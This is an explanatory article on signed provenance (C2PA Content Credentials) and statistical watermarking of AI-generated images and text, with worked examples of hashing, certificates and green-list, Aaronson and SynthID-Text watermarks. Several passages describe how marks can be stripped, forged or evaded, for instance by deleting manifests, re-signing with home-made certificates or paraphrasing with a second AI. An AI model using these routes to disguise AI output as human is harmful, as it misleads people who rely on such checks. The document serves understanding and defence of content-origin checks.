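# Signed provenance and statistical watermarking as ways to identify AI-generated content

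## What the two methods are and what they are meant to establish

Signed provenance and statistical watermarking are two technical methods for identifying text, images, video and audio that came from an AI system. Signed provenance attaches a record of origin and edits to a file, with a digital signature that exposes any later change to the record. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and its records are publicly called Content Credentials. A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in the words, pixels or sound that a detector (software with the right key or model) can test for. Both methods require someone, usually the provider (the company that supplies the AI system), to add the record or watermark before the content is released.

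Suppose an AI system generates a photorealistic image of a flooded underground station and an eyewitness account of the evacuation, and a stranger sees both in a social media feed. Looking closely at the image gives her only weak evidence of whether it is AI-generated. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) reports that participants in a 2025 Microsoft study correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, and it puts human judgement of text close to chance. She can search for news of a flood, which is often the most useful thing to do. If the provider marked its output, she may also be able to run two technical checks, one for a signed record in the image file and one for a watermark in the pixels or the words.

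### Hashes, signatures and certificates

To sign the image, the provider's software first computes a hash, a short number of fixed length that a standard formula derives from the file's data. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single pixel gives a different one, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. The software writes the hash into the record (which C2PA calls the manifest), along with statements about the image, such as that it came from a generative model. It then signs the whole record.

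Signing uses two mathematically linked large numbers, called keys. The signer produces the signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check it. A valid signature shows that the signer held that private key and that nobody has altered the record since the signing. The checking software then recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the record. If they match, the record belongs to this image and nobody has edited the image since the signing.

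She still does not know whose key it was. For that she needs a certificate, a statement from an issuing organisation that a given public key belongs to a given company or device. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the format that web browsers use to check websites, and C2PA (2025) attributes the choice to a general preference for established technology over new technology. Each checking tool has a trust list of the issuers whose certificates it accepts. A forger can make a pair of keys and sign a false record, and the signature will pass the mathematical check, but the forger lacks a certificate from an issuer on the list.

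The guarantee covers the record. If a trusted signer writes something false in it, the signature is exactly as valid as before.

### Tokens, detectors and two kinds of error

The eyewitness paragraph poses a different problem, because copying text from one window to another usually carries only the characters and leaves behind any record attached to the original file. A watermark puts the signal into the choice of words. Language models write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and choose each one from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*). At every step the model assigns a probability to each token, and the software draws one partly by chance. A watermark replaces some of that chance with a secret rule that favours certain tokens at each position. The finished text therefore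 contains more of those tokens than ordinary writing would, and a detector with the key can count them and calculate how improbable the count is.

The result is a probability, so detectors make mistakes. A false positive is an unmarked item that the detector reports as marked, and a false negative is a marked item that it misses. With the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main worked example, the theoretical false positive rate is 3 in 100,000, so a platform that ran a million human-written paragraphs through the detector would expect to wrongly flag about 30. They also generated about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens with a small open model, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The misses were mostly passages where the model had little freedom in its wording, typically because it was reciting memorised text. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases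 false negatives.

That rate of 3 in 100,000 assumes each token is an independent draw, but real writing repeats itself. If the rule happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a human-written article about the former president will accumulate favoured tokens by accident. The paper's remedy is to have the detector count each repeated phrase only once.

The word "key" also means something different in watermarking. A signer can publish the public key because nobody can sign with it, but a watermark key has no part that is safe to publish. In *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques*, Hartung and Kutter (1999) warned that a watermark stays robust only as long as it is not readable by everyone, and that attackers can test against a public detector even if its workings are hidden. Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow for either a public detector or a private one behind the provider's own interface. With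 a private detector, outsiders can check only what the provider lets them check.

The two methods are also meant to respond to edits in opposite ways, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). A signature should become invalid when somebody alters the signed document, whereas a watermark on AI output should remain detectable after considerable alteration.

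### Four questions that people confuse

When people ask whether an image is "real", they may be asking whether AI was involved in making it, which tool produced it, who used the tool, or whether what it shows happened. A mark helps answer some of these questions much more than others.

Both methods can provide evidence that AI was involved in making a piece of content, but neither can show that it wasn't. A C2PA record has a field for AI involvement, and a detected watermark is evidence that a system that adds the watermark wrote at least part of the text. An image without a mark may come from a camera, from a model whose provider adds no marks, or from a model that does add them, if someone later removed the record. C2PA's published answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe".

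The tool that produced the content is easier to identify. A signed record comes with the certificate of the software or hardware that made the record. A watermark points to whoever controls the key. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a watermarking scheme meant to prove afterwards that a text came from GPT, OpenAI's language model. The scheme would not have helped identify text from a competitor's model.

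By default, neither method identifies the person who made the content. C2PA leaves human identity out of its core specification to protect privacy, though extensions allow a creator to add a name. A watermark may carry no information beyond its own presence. However, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that some kinds can hold arbitrary data, including unique identifiers. A provider that put a different identifier in each output and kept a log could trace any of them to an account.

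Neither method establishes whether content is true. C2PA states that provenance information alone is not enough to determine whether content is accurate, and NIST notes that people can get around a technical check by taking legitimate content out of context. If the flood picture were a genuine photograph from ten years ago with an intact camera signature, it would pass every check, but the post would still deceive people about current conditions. An AI-generated diagram of the station's drainage, meanwhile, might be correct in every detail.

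### Marks, labels and classifiers

A mark is meant for software to read, while a label is a notice that a viewer sees, such as a badge on a post or a line reading "made with AI". A platform may or may not show a label when it finds a mark. Some labels are part of the image itself, such as the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on pictures its AI generates. People often call these visible marks watermarks too. Hartung and Kutter found the name confusing in the 1990s and excluded visible marks from their definition, but the confusion has since grown. In *AI Watermarking* (2026), Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues read 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the European Union. They found that the documents used "watermarking" to mean hidden patterns alone, hidden and visible marks together, or any method of tracking origin, including signed metadata.

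Classifiers, a separate family of methods, use traces that AI systems tend to leave, such as characteristic phrasing, to estimate whether content is AI-generated. They don't require the provider's cooperation, so they can in principle detect output from a model that carries no mark. But providers train their models to produce content that resembles human work, so every improvement in the model removes some of the evidence. Susser and colleagues describe this relationship as adversarial, in contrast to watermarking, where the provider plants the evidence. The planted pattern also makes it possible to calculate a false positive rate in advance, whereas a classifier's rate can only be measured on samples and may not hold for text that differs from them. Fábrega and colleagues cite high false positive rates and easy evasion as the known weaknesses of classifiers. OpenAI released a classifier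 and later took it down.

### Where the methods came from

Marks of origin are far older than computers. The oldest known watermarked paper dates from 1292 and comes from Fabriano in Italy, where about 40 mills made sheets that buyers could not easily tell apart. Hartung and Kutter also recount a French court case of 1887 in which watermarks proved that someone had backdated two letters. The scandal led President Grévy to resign.

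*The first 50 years of electronic watermarking* (2002) traces electronic watermarking back to 1954. Digital image watermarking followed in 1990 and, independently, around 1993. The field grew rapidly in the mid-1990s because owners of films, music and pictures feared piracy and wanted to show that a work was theirs. AI marks instead identify content as synthetic. Susser and colleagues infer that the older marks had to be hard to forge, while the new ones have to be hard to remove. This slightly overstates the difference, because pirates also had good reason to remove marks, and Hartung and Kutter already listed resistance to hostile attack among the basic requirements.

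Signed provenance for media began as a response to undisclosed editing. On 4 November 2019 Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative together with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) discusses attribution, meaning who changed a picture and by how much, and does not mention generative AI. Microsoft and the BBC were leading a parallel effort for news, Project Origin. The two efforts merged their technical work on 22 February 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA (C2PA, 2021). C2PA published a draft specification that September.

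Proposals to watermark the output of large language models arrived soon after. By November 2022 Grinbaum and Adomaitis had made an ethical case for watermarking, which Wright (2022) summarised in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*. Aaronson, halfway through a year at OpenAI, gave his lecture in the middle of that month and posted it on the 28th (*Archive for November, 2022*). OpenAI had a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He also considered the simpler alternative of storing everything GPT writes and searching it on request, but saw that an answer about one text could reveal how other people had been using the system. OpenAI later decided against deploying the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published their method in January 2023 with open code, so that anyone could test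 it.

### Four positions and four disputes

Some people favor signing. Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, whose company sells provenance technology, called provenance "the only viable, scalable long-term solution" in C2PA's founding release. Others prefer watermarking because a signal inside the content travels with it. Susser and colleagues lean this way, but they would use watermarks to estimate how much synthetic material is circulating, much as epidemiologists test wastewater, and would not rely on them to judge a single item. NIST sees value in combining a durable watermark, which can survive the move between platforms, with signed metadata, which gives more detail when it arrives intact. Others would rely on neither method because they consider the marks too fragile, too ambiguous and too easy for a determined deceiver to avoid.

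Much of the disagreement is about whether the marks survive. C2PA concedes that people can remove its metadata, and Aaronson conceded that paraphrasing the text with a second AI would defeat his watermark, so the dispute is over how often marks disappear in ordinary use and how much effort deliberate removal takes. Adoption is also in dispute because marking offers providers little obvious commercial reward. Fábrega and colleagues expect providers to put other priorities ahead of marking without outside pressure, which EU rules began to apply in 2026. People who run a model on their own computers can leave the mark out altogether.

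People who otherwise agree about the technology disagree about privacy. A record detailed enough to authenticate a human rights worker's footage of police violence may also expose the person who filmed it, and a hidden identifier could do the same without the user knowing it was there. Accountability is difficult because a mark may not identify the person responsible for the content. A watermark in the eyewitness paragraph would identify the model's provider, not the person who posted the paragraph. That person could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had only used the tool to tidy up their own account of a flood they saw.

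## Signed provenance: how content credentials work and the case for them

If the provider signs its output, the picture of the flooded station leaves its servers as an ordinary JPEG file with an extra block of data called the manifest. A manifest has three parts. Assertions are individual statements about the image, such as which software made it. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each. The claim signature is the provider's digital signature on the claim. Anyone who alters an assertion therefore has to change its hash in the claim, which invalidates the signature.

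### From the image model to the signed file

The provider's software starts with the assertions. An ordinary manifest needs at least two: a list of actions, and a hard binding, which is the hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. For a new image, the first action is "created", which gives the time, the name of the software and a source type, stored in a field named digitalSourceType. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the list of possible values. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) treats the field as the primary machine-readable signal of AI involvement. The value is trainedAlgorithmicMedia for an image that comes entirely from a model, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia for a photograph altered with generative AI, and compositeSynthetic for a collage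 with at least one AI-generated element.

The current version of the standard, 2.4, has a separate assertion for details about the model, c2pa.ai-disclosure. Only the type of model is mandatory. The provider can add the model's name, an identifier and the degree of human oversight. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, a code file that implements the assertion, lists three values for oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. The provider can also store what C2PA calls the generation recipe, meaning the prompt, any reference images and settings such as the random seed. Prompts can contain personal information, so C2PA advises getting the consent of whoever wrote them.

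Next the software hashes the image and puts the result in the hard binding. It then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in the claim and signs the claim with the provider's private key. The signature includes the provider's certificate and any intermediate certificates linking it to an issuer on the trust list, so a checking tool needs to store only the certificates of the issuers at the top of the chain.

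Certificates expire, and a manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when its certificate does. To prevent this, the software can send a hash derived from the finished signature to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that signs it together with the current time. Someone who checks the file after the certificate expires can then confirm that the provider signed it while the certificate was valid. The timestamp dates only the signature, so an old photograph signed today carries today's timestamp.

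### What one changed byte does

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns any data into a number written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For "hello" the number begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit, but their hashes have no visible resemblance. If someone changes one byte of a two-megabyte picture, its hash changes just as completely and no longer matches the hard binding. The binding breaks whether the change is harmless recompression or a forged face.

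The manifest has to sit inside the file whose hash it contains, but inserting it would change that hash. C2PA avoids this with an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the hash skips. In an example from version 2.3 of the specification, the range starts at byte 9,960 and runs for 4,213 bytes, so the hash covers bytes 0 to 9,959 and everything from byte 14,173 to the end of the file. The software fills the range with placeholder data, computes the hash over the rest of the file, and then writes the finished manifest into the range.

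The hash excludes the bytes that hold the manifest, but the signature protects most of them. An assertion records the start and length of the excluded range, so nobody can widen it later without breaking the signature. The exception is the padding, spare zeros that keep the manifest at its reserved size, which someone could alter without causing validation to fail. C2PA therefore requires signing software to ensure that changes to excluded bytes cannot alter how the file is interpreted. It also prefers a single excluded range where possible, because more ranges give an attacker more places to insert data.

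The combined effect is easiest to see from the position of someone who wants to pass the generated picture off as a photograph.

| What the person does | What the checking tool finds |
|---|---|
| Retouches one pixel | The picture's hash does not match the hard binding |
| Changes the source type from AI-generated to camera capture | The assertion's hash does not match the claim |
| Makes the same change and corrects the hash in the claim | The signature fails |
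| Does all that and signs the claim again with a home-made certificate | Everything matches, but the signer is not on the trust list |
| Deletes the whole manifest | No Content Credentials |

Deleting the manifest takes the least skill and produces no error message, so in practice how often manifests go missing matters more than how strong the hash is.

### When somebody edits the picture

Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives the file intact and crops it in an editing program that supports the standard. The crop changes the bytes, so the provider's hard binding no longer matches, and the program writes a second manifest. This manifest's first action is "opened" instead of "created", and it lists the original image as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier file or input used to make the current one. The program then lists the edits, adds a hash of the cropped file and signs with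 its own certificate. The file now contains both manifests, and the newer one is the active manifest because it comes last.

An ingredient can be the parent of the new file, a component placed in it, or an input such as a prompt. Editing tools can also record which part of a file changed. C2PA's examples include a 415 by 390 pixel rectangle where AI removed a tree from the background, and a video in which AI replaced a speaker's face between seconds 32.5 and 47. An editor may delete some assertions from an older manifest, for instance to protect a source's location, but must note that something is missing. Nobody may delete the list of actions or the hard binding.

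The checking tool compares the file only with the active manifest. It can still confirm that the provider signed the older manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but the older hash describes a file that the viewer doesn't have. The viewer therefore has to trust the editing program's record of how the two pictures are linked. C2PA requires the program to validate each ingredient on import and record the result, which is a reasonable safeguard if the program works properly. But a compromised program could cite a genuine manifest as the parent of an unrelated picture, and every signature would pass. Manifests can include a thumbnail, which would at least let the viewer compare the earlier picture with the current one.

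If the desk uses a program that doesn't support the standard, the file's history has a gap. A later tool can open the file and sign a new manifest, and C2PA's view is that people can still trust the file if they trust that last signer. But the record then covers only what happened from the last signature onwards, and the viewer has to rely on the signer for the rest.

### Whom the checking tool trusts

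The stranger who finds the picture in her feed can save it and upload it to a free public checking site. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes two positive results. "Valid" means that the manifest is intact and matches the file. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also traces back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. The forger with the home-made certificate gets "valid" but not "trusted", so a "valid" result alone is very weak evidence of who signed the file.

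C2PA introduced an official trust list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024, though it ran the list informally until the conformance programme took it over. It keeps a second list for time-stamping authorities. Each entry can have a start and an end date, so C2PA can stop accepting an issuer's new signatures while still accepting older, timestamped ones. The lists are a minimum, and C2PA recommends that checking tools let users add other issuers. A tool may also let users keep a private address book of individual signers they know, which a news agency could use to recognise its own freelancers. Two tools that both work correctly can therefore disagree about whether the same file is trusted.

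Products and issuers qualify through the conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025. It covers tools that create or check manifests and the authorities that issue certificates. Applicants sign a legal agreement and supply evidence, including a description of how they generate and store signing keys and how they prevent misuse. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Companies can also implement the standard without joining, but C2PA warns that their manifests may not work with other companies' tools and suggests that buyers ask for a demonstration.

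Products that create manifests receive an assurance level, which the issuer writes into the certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines the level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, by the certificate vendor SSL.com, explains that Level 2, the higher of the two levels, has stricter security requirements than Level 1, and that higher levels often require special hardware to hold the keys. The level helps readers judge whether a thief could have stolen the key or tampered with the app, but not whether the person using the app was honest.

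### The supporters' case

Supporters like signing partly because it doesn't involve a statistical guess. Checking a hash doesn't require anyone to decide how many false positives are acceptable, as detecting a watermark does. The chance that an unrelated file has the same SHA-256 hash is about 1 in 10^77, so no teacher or editor will accuse someone because of a chance match. This is an advantage over any watermark, but the certainty applies only to the link between the manifest and the file.

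The result also identifies the signer, usually a company or a device rather than a person, and C2PA bases its whole trust model on that identity. If the provider of the flood picture signs it, the stranger learns which company vouches that it is AI-generated. If the company's key leaks, the issuer can revoke the certificate. C2PA encourages signers to attach a report of the certificate's status from the issuer at the time of signing, so that files signed before a revocation remain valid.

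Content Credentials can also give more detail than a yes-or-no mark. C2PA presents them as a way to find out who created a file, whether AI was used, and whether anyone edited it afterwards. A manifest can record the tool, the region and the order of the changes, which helps distinguish a portrait that a model generated from one in which a photographer used AI to remove a lamp post. A yes-or-no mark would give both portraits the same label, which many photographers would resent.

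Anyone can also verify the signature and hash of an embedded manifest without asking the provider, because the specification is public and the maths needs no secret key. A newsroom that distrusts an AI company can write its own tool to check that company's signatures, which it couldn't do with a private watermark detector. C2PA adds that X.509 certificates have been used for decades, both on the web and in PDF signatures. That is a good argument for the signature itself but a weaker one for the software around it, since a camera or phone app can have faults that a web server doesn't.

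### Marking what is real

Signing can provide positive evidence that a photograph came from a camera, which watermarks on AI output cannot. C2PA's source types include one for media that a device captured, and its 2026 paper covers non-synthetic content as well as AI output. The Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, an account of prototypes from a Stanford research group and its partners, calls the signed record a birth certificate for the picture. The camera signs at capture with a key inside protected hardware, so the record exists before anyone can edit the file.

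Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, took this further in a post at the end of 2025. As Engadget's *Instagram chief* reports, he expects platforms to identify AI content well at first and then get worse at it as the models improve. He concluded that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media" and suggested that camera manufacturers sign pictures at capture. (C2PA uses "fingerprint" for something else, a value computed from the content that helps find similar files.)

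The argument for signing real media is strong. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a model that leaves no mark, whatever rules honest providers follow. A photojournalist wants people to believe the picture, so they have good reason to keep its record intact. Signing therefore gives the work to people who benefit from it. It also shifts work from platforms to camera makers, which is convenient for Instagram, and Engadget says it is easy to see why the approach appeals to Instagram's parent company, Meta.

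Signed photographs are useful even when few cameras sign, because each one carries its own evidence. A missing signature is a useful warning only when almost everyone signs and the signatures stay attached as pictures are shared. Suppose a hypothetical feed has 1,000 news pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated and unsigned. If cameras sign 5% of the 900 genuine ones, 955 pictures are unsigned and 10.5% of those are AI-generated, hardly more than the 10% in the whole feed. If cameras sign 95% of the genuine ones, only 145 pictures are unsigned and 69% of those are AI-generated. Until both conditions are met, C2PA's advice to treat files without credentials cautiously would cast suspicion on a great many genuine pictures, including every photograph that predates signing cameras.

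"Real" is also harder to define than Mosseri's contrast suggests. A photograph sharpened with generative AI came from a camera and contains AI output. C2PA has a source type for this case, so signing can document the mixture, but viewers and platforms still have to decide how much AI they will accept in a picture they call real.

### A valid signature on a false statement

The most common objection to signed provenance is that a false statement can carry a valid signature. C2PA accepts this, and its guiding principles exclude judging whether provenance data is good or bad. If a signer with a good certificate marks a generated picture as a camera capture, the hash matches, the signature verifies, and the checking tool shows "trusted".

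Some statements in a manifest do not come from the signer. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which the signer makes, from "gathered" ones, which the signing software only passes on. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* gives anything a human typed in as an example of gathered assertions. The hard binding may also cover GPS coordinates in a photograph's ordinary metadata, so that nobody can change them unnoticed, but the signer takes no responsibility for their accuracy. If the software copies the same coordinates into a created assertion, the signer does vouch for them. Few people who see a map pin next to a photograph would know whether the signer vouches for the location.

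Supporters reply that a named signer has something to lose. A company that signs false statements can lose its certificate or its place on the list of conforming products, and everyone can see which files it signed. How much this helps depends on the statement. An AI provider has little reason to lie when it signs a picture as AI-generated, so the signature is good evidence. A false claim that a picture is a real photograph is far more useful to a deceiver, who may not need to corrupt the signer. Pointing a signing camera at a high-quality screen could be enough, unless the camera records something that reveals the screen. Signing real photographs is the use Mosseri finds most promising, but it is also where a valid signature on a false statement does the most damage. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a technical study of the specifications, advises against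 relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

The signature is still useful despite this objection. Courts and editors routinely work with statements that might be false, and they prefer to know who made them. A signed manifest identifies who made the claims in it, but they still have to judge whether the signer is reliable and was in a position to know.

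### Plain text has nowhere to put a manifest

Content credentials are harder to attach to the eyewitness account of the evacuation than to the picture. Image files, PDFs and common office documents have room for extra data, but plain text does not. A publisher can keep the manifest in a separate file or an online repository, but a paragraph pasted elsewhere has no link back to it.

PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three ways of embedding a manifest in text that version 2.4 of the standard includes. The first is for web pages. The second puts the manifest in a comment block or header, which suits source code and similar structured files. The third is for unstructured text and encodes the manifest as invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors,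 which normally follow a visible character and choose between versions of its shape. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can replace each byte of the manifest with one selector. When someone copies the text, the selectors can be copied with it.

The result is bulky and fragile. A manifest of 4,213 bytes, the size in the JPEG example, would add more than 4,000 invisible characters, several times the length of the paragraph it describes. If someone copies only half the paragraph, the hash no longer matches, and if they retype it, the manifest is lost. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a library that implements it, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other embedding is feasible.

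People who work on Unicode have objected too. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules for variation selectors. They accept that its design is unlikely to harm search or text display, but doubt that metadata belongs in plain text at all. They suspect that the EU's marking rules, which cover text as well as images, created some of the urgency. They also report that Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, intended to argue that the EU should exclude plain text when it enforces those rules. Even C2PA's own members do not seem to expect much from a signed manifest in text that people copy, trim and paste.

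## Text watermarks: how word choices carry a signal and the case for them

The eyewitness account of the evacuation has no reliable place for a manifest. A text watermark instead hides its signal in the account's few hundred word choices, all of which the provider's software makes.

### How a model picks the next token

Suppose the model has written "Water was pouring down the". It gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Say that "stairs" gets 60%, "steps" 25% and "escalator" 10%, with the other 5% spread over thousands of tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the probabilities for the next position.

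Developers can adjust the odds before the draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the top one. Some systems also discard all but the few most likely tokens. A watermark can only use the randomness that remains after these adjustments. Entropy is the usual measure of this randomness. It is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

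### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the easiest scheme to follow. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token and seeds a random number generator with the result. The generator is used to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, so the same previous token always produces the same split. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ (gamma), often half.

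In the strict version, the software never picks a red token. A human writer would pick one about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 tokens without one is 1 in 65,536. But the strict rule damages the text. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model can't finish the name.

The soft version adds a constant, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, a green token's weight in the draw is multiplied by e², about 7.4. If "steps" and "escalator" are green and everything else is red, "steps" goes from 25% to 57%, "escalator" from 10% to 23%, and "stairs" falls from 60% to 19%. Any of the three makes a good sentence. After "Barack", where "Obama" might have 99% of the probability, the bonus matters much less, because "Obama" keeps 93% even if it is red and every alternative is green.

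To test a text, the detector rebuilds each green list from the preceding token and counts the green tokens. It then compares the count, G, with what chance would produce in a text of T tokens:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose the eyewitness account has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green for each token, and 130 tokens are green. The expected number is 100, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, so z is about 4.2. That just passes the threshold of 4 in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main example.

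The watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. In the table, the green share stays at 65% while the length varies. The last column uses the standard bell-curve approximation.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of a score this high in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
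| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

A provider that wants to mark shorter texts can increase the bonus (δ), but the writing may suffer because a larger bonus makes the model choose words it would otherwise have rated as poor. In tests on 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 77% of marked passages at δ = 1, 98% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5.

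### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson's scheme avoids this trade-off. He explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the software calculates a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, using the secret key, the candidate and the few tokens before it. These numbers are pseudorandom, meaning they look random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

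Suppose r is 0.5 for "stairs", 0.9 for "steps" and 0.95 for "escalator", and ignore the rarer options. "Stairs" gets 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31. "Steps" gets 0.9^4, or 0.66, and "escalator" gets 0.95^10, or 0.60, so "steps" wins. "Escalator" had the highest r, but at a probability of 10% it would have needed an r of about 0.96 to win.

The exponent 1/p makes each token win with exactly the probability p that the model assigned to it. A token's result falls below a value x with probability x^p, so the density of its result at x is p·x^(p−1). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so all their results fall below x with probability x^(1−p). The product of these two expressions is p for every x, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives p. Over many random keys, "stairs" still wins 60% of the time.

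The detector can recalculate r for every token without the prompt or the model's probabilities, because r depends only on the key and the tokens. It then adds up log(1/(1 − r)) over the whole text. In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average term is 1. In marked text, r tends to be high, because a token with a high r is more likely to be chosen. If the model had two equally likely options at every step, the average would be 1.5. A 200-token marked text would then score around 300, compared with around 200 for unmarked text, where the standard deviation is only about 14.

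Aaronson also proved a bound on how many tokens the detector needs. It grows with the logarithm of the required confidence and with one over the square of the average entropy, so cutting the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length, but halving the entropy quadruples it. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, kept Aaronson's way of choosing tokens but replaced the detector's score. The new detector is close to the theoretical best for one that doesn't know the model, under the simplifying assumption that each position's token probabilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. In theory, it reduces the required length most when the next token is highly predictable. If each position has a dominant token and one alternative with a small probability β, the length needed grows roughly as 1/β, while Aaronson's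 bound grows nearly as 1/β².

### How text can keep its usual odds and still carry a mark

A text watermark can be detected even when it leaves the odds of each word unchanged. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains this with ten coin flips. In its example, a provider draws ten secret numbers between 0 and 1 and calls each flip heads if its number is below a half. The flips look fair to everyone else, but someone with the secret numbers can check whether all ten match. Flips made without those numbers would all match only once in 1,024 tries on average.

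The guarantee holds only on average over keys. Once the provider has fixed a key, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same values of r, so the simplest version of Aaronson's scheme would give everyone who sent the same prompt the same answer. He suggested mixing in some truly random draws, which weakens the watermark. Repeating a phrase within one answer also leads to the same values of r, which can send the model into a loop.

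### Knockout rounds in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key to give every candidate a secret score of 0 or 1 for each round. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates using the model's usual probabilities, so likely words can appear several times. In each round, it pairs the candidates at random and advances the one with the higher score for that round, breaking ties at random.

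In the flood example, the eight draws might be five copies of "stairs", two of "steps" and one of "escalator". In the first round, "stairs" might score 0 and the other two words 1. If three copies of "stairs" are paired with other words, they lose, and "stairs" advances only from the match between its remaining two copies. The second and third rounds each use fresh scores. In the second, "stairs" and "escalator" might score 1 and "steps" 0. If "escalator" wins the final with another 1, it has scored 1 in every round. To test a text, the detector recalculates each token's scores and takes their average, which should be about 0.5 in unmarked writing and higher in marked writing.

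The tournament preserves the model's odds as long as each match has two competitors. The secret scores are unrelated to how likely a word is, so over many keys the two competitors are equally likely to win. Drawing two words and tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives the same odds as drawing one. Three competitors would change the odds. If two of the three draws were "stairs" and the third was "steps", "stairs" would win 7 times in 12 instead of 8. SynthID-Text has an optional mode with larger matches, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces quality.

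To prevent loops, the software doesn't mark a token if it has already used the same four preceding tokens to mark one earlier in the answer. With this rule, the guarantee covers a whole answer, averaged over keys, but not a collection of answers. Dathathri and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt became less varied. Aaronson's scheme reduced variety even more for the same detection performance.

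Dathathri and colleagues usually ran 30 rounds. Drawing a separate candidate for every place in a tournament of that size would take more than a billion draws, so the software can work directly on the table of probabilities. On a small open model, the watermark added 0.57% to the time per token. SynthID-Text detected more marked text of a given length than Aaronson's scheme did, particularly at low temperatures. The comparison allowed a false positive rate of 1%, which would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million unmarked paragraphs, compared with about 30 at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold.

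Google then tested the watermark on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model but were well within chance variation.

This is good evidence that users were about as satisfied with marked answers as with unmarked ones. But the test counted only people who rated an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and someone who sees a single answer can't tell whether other people received a similar one. It also didn't measure how well the detector worked. In a separate study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. That study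 used Gemma 7B, which is far smaller than the models people now use for serious writing.

### Text that leaves little choice

All three schemes work only when more than one next word is possible. If two words are equally likely, a single tournament round raises the winner's average secret score from 0.5 to 0.625. If only one word is possible, every competitor in the tournament is that word, and the average stays at 0.5. Lattimore shows that a watermark that preserves the model's word probabilities is impossible when there is no entropy.

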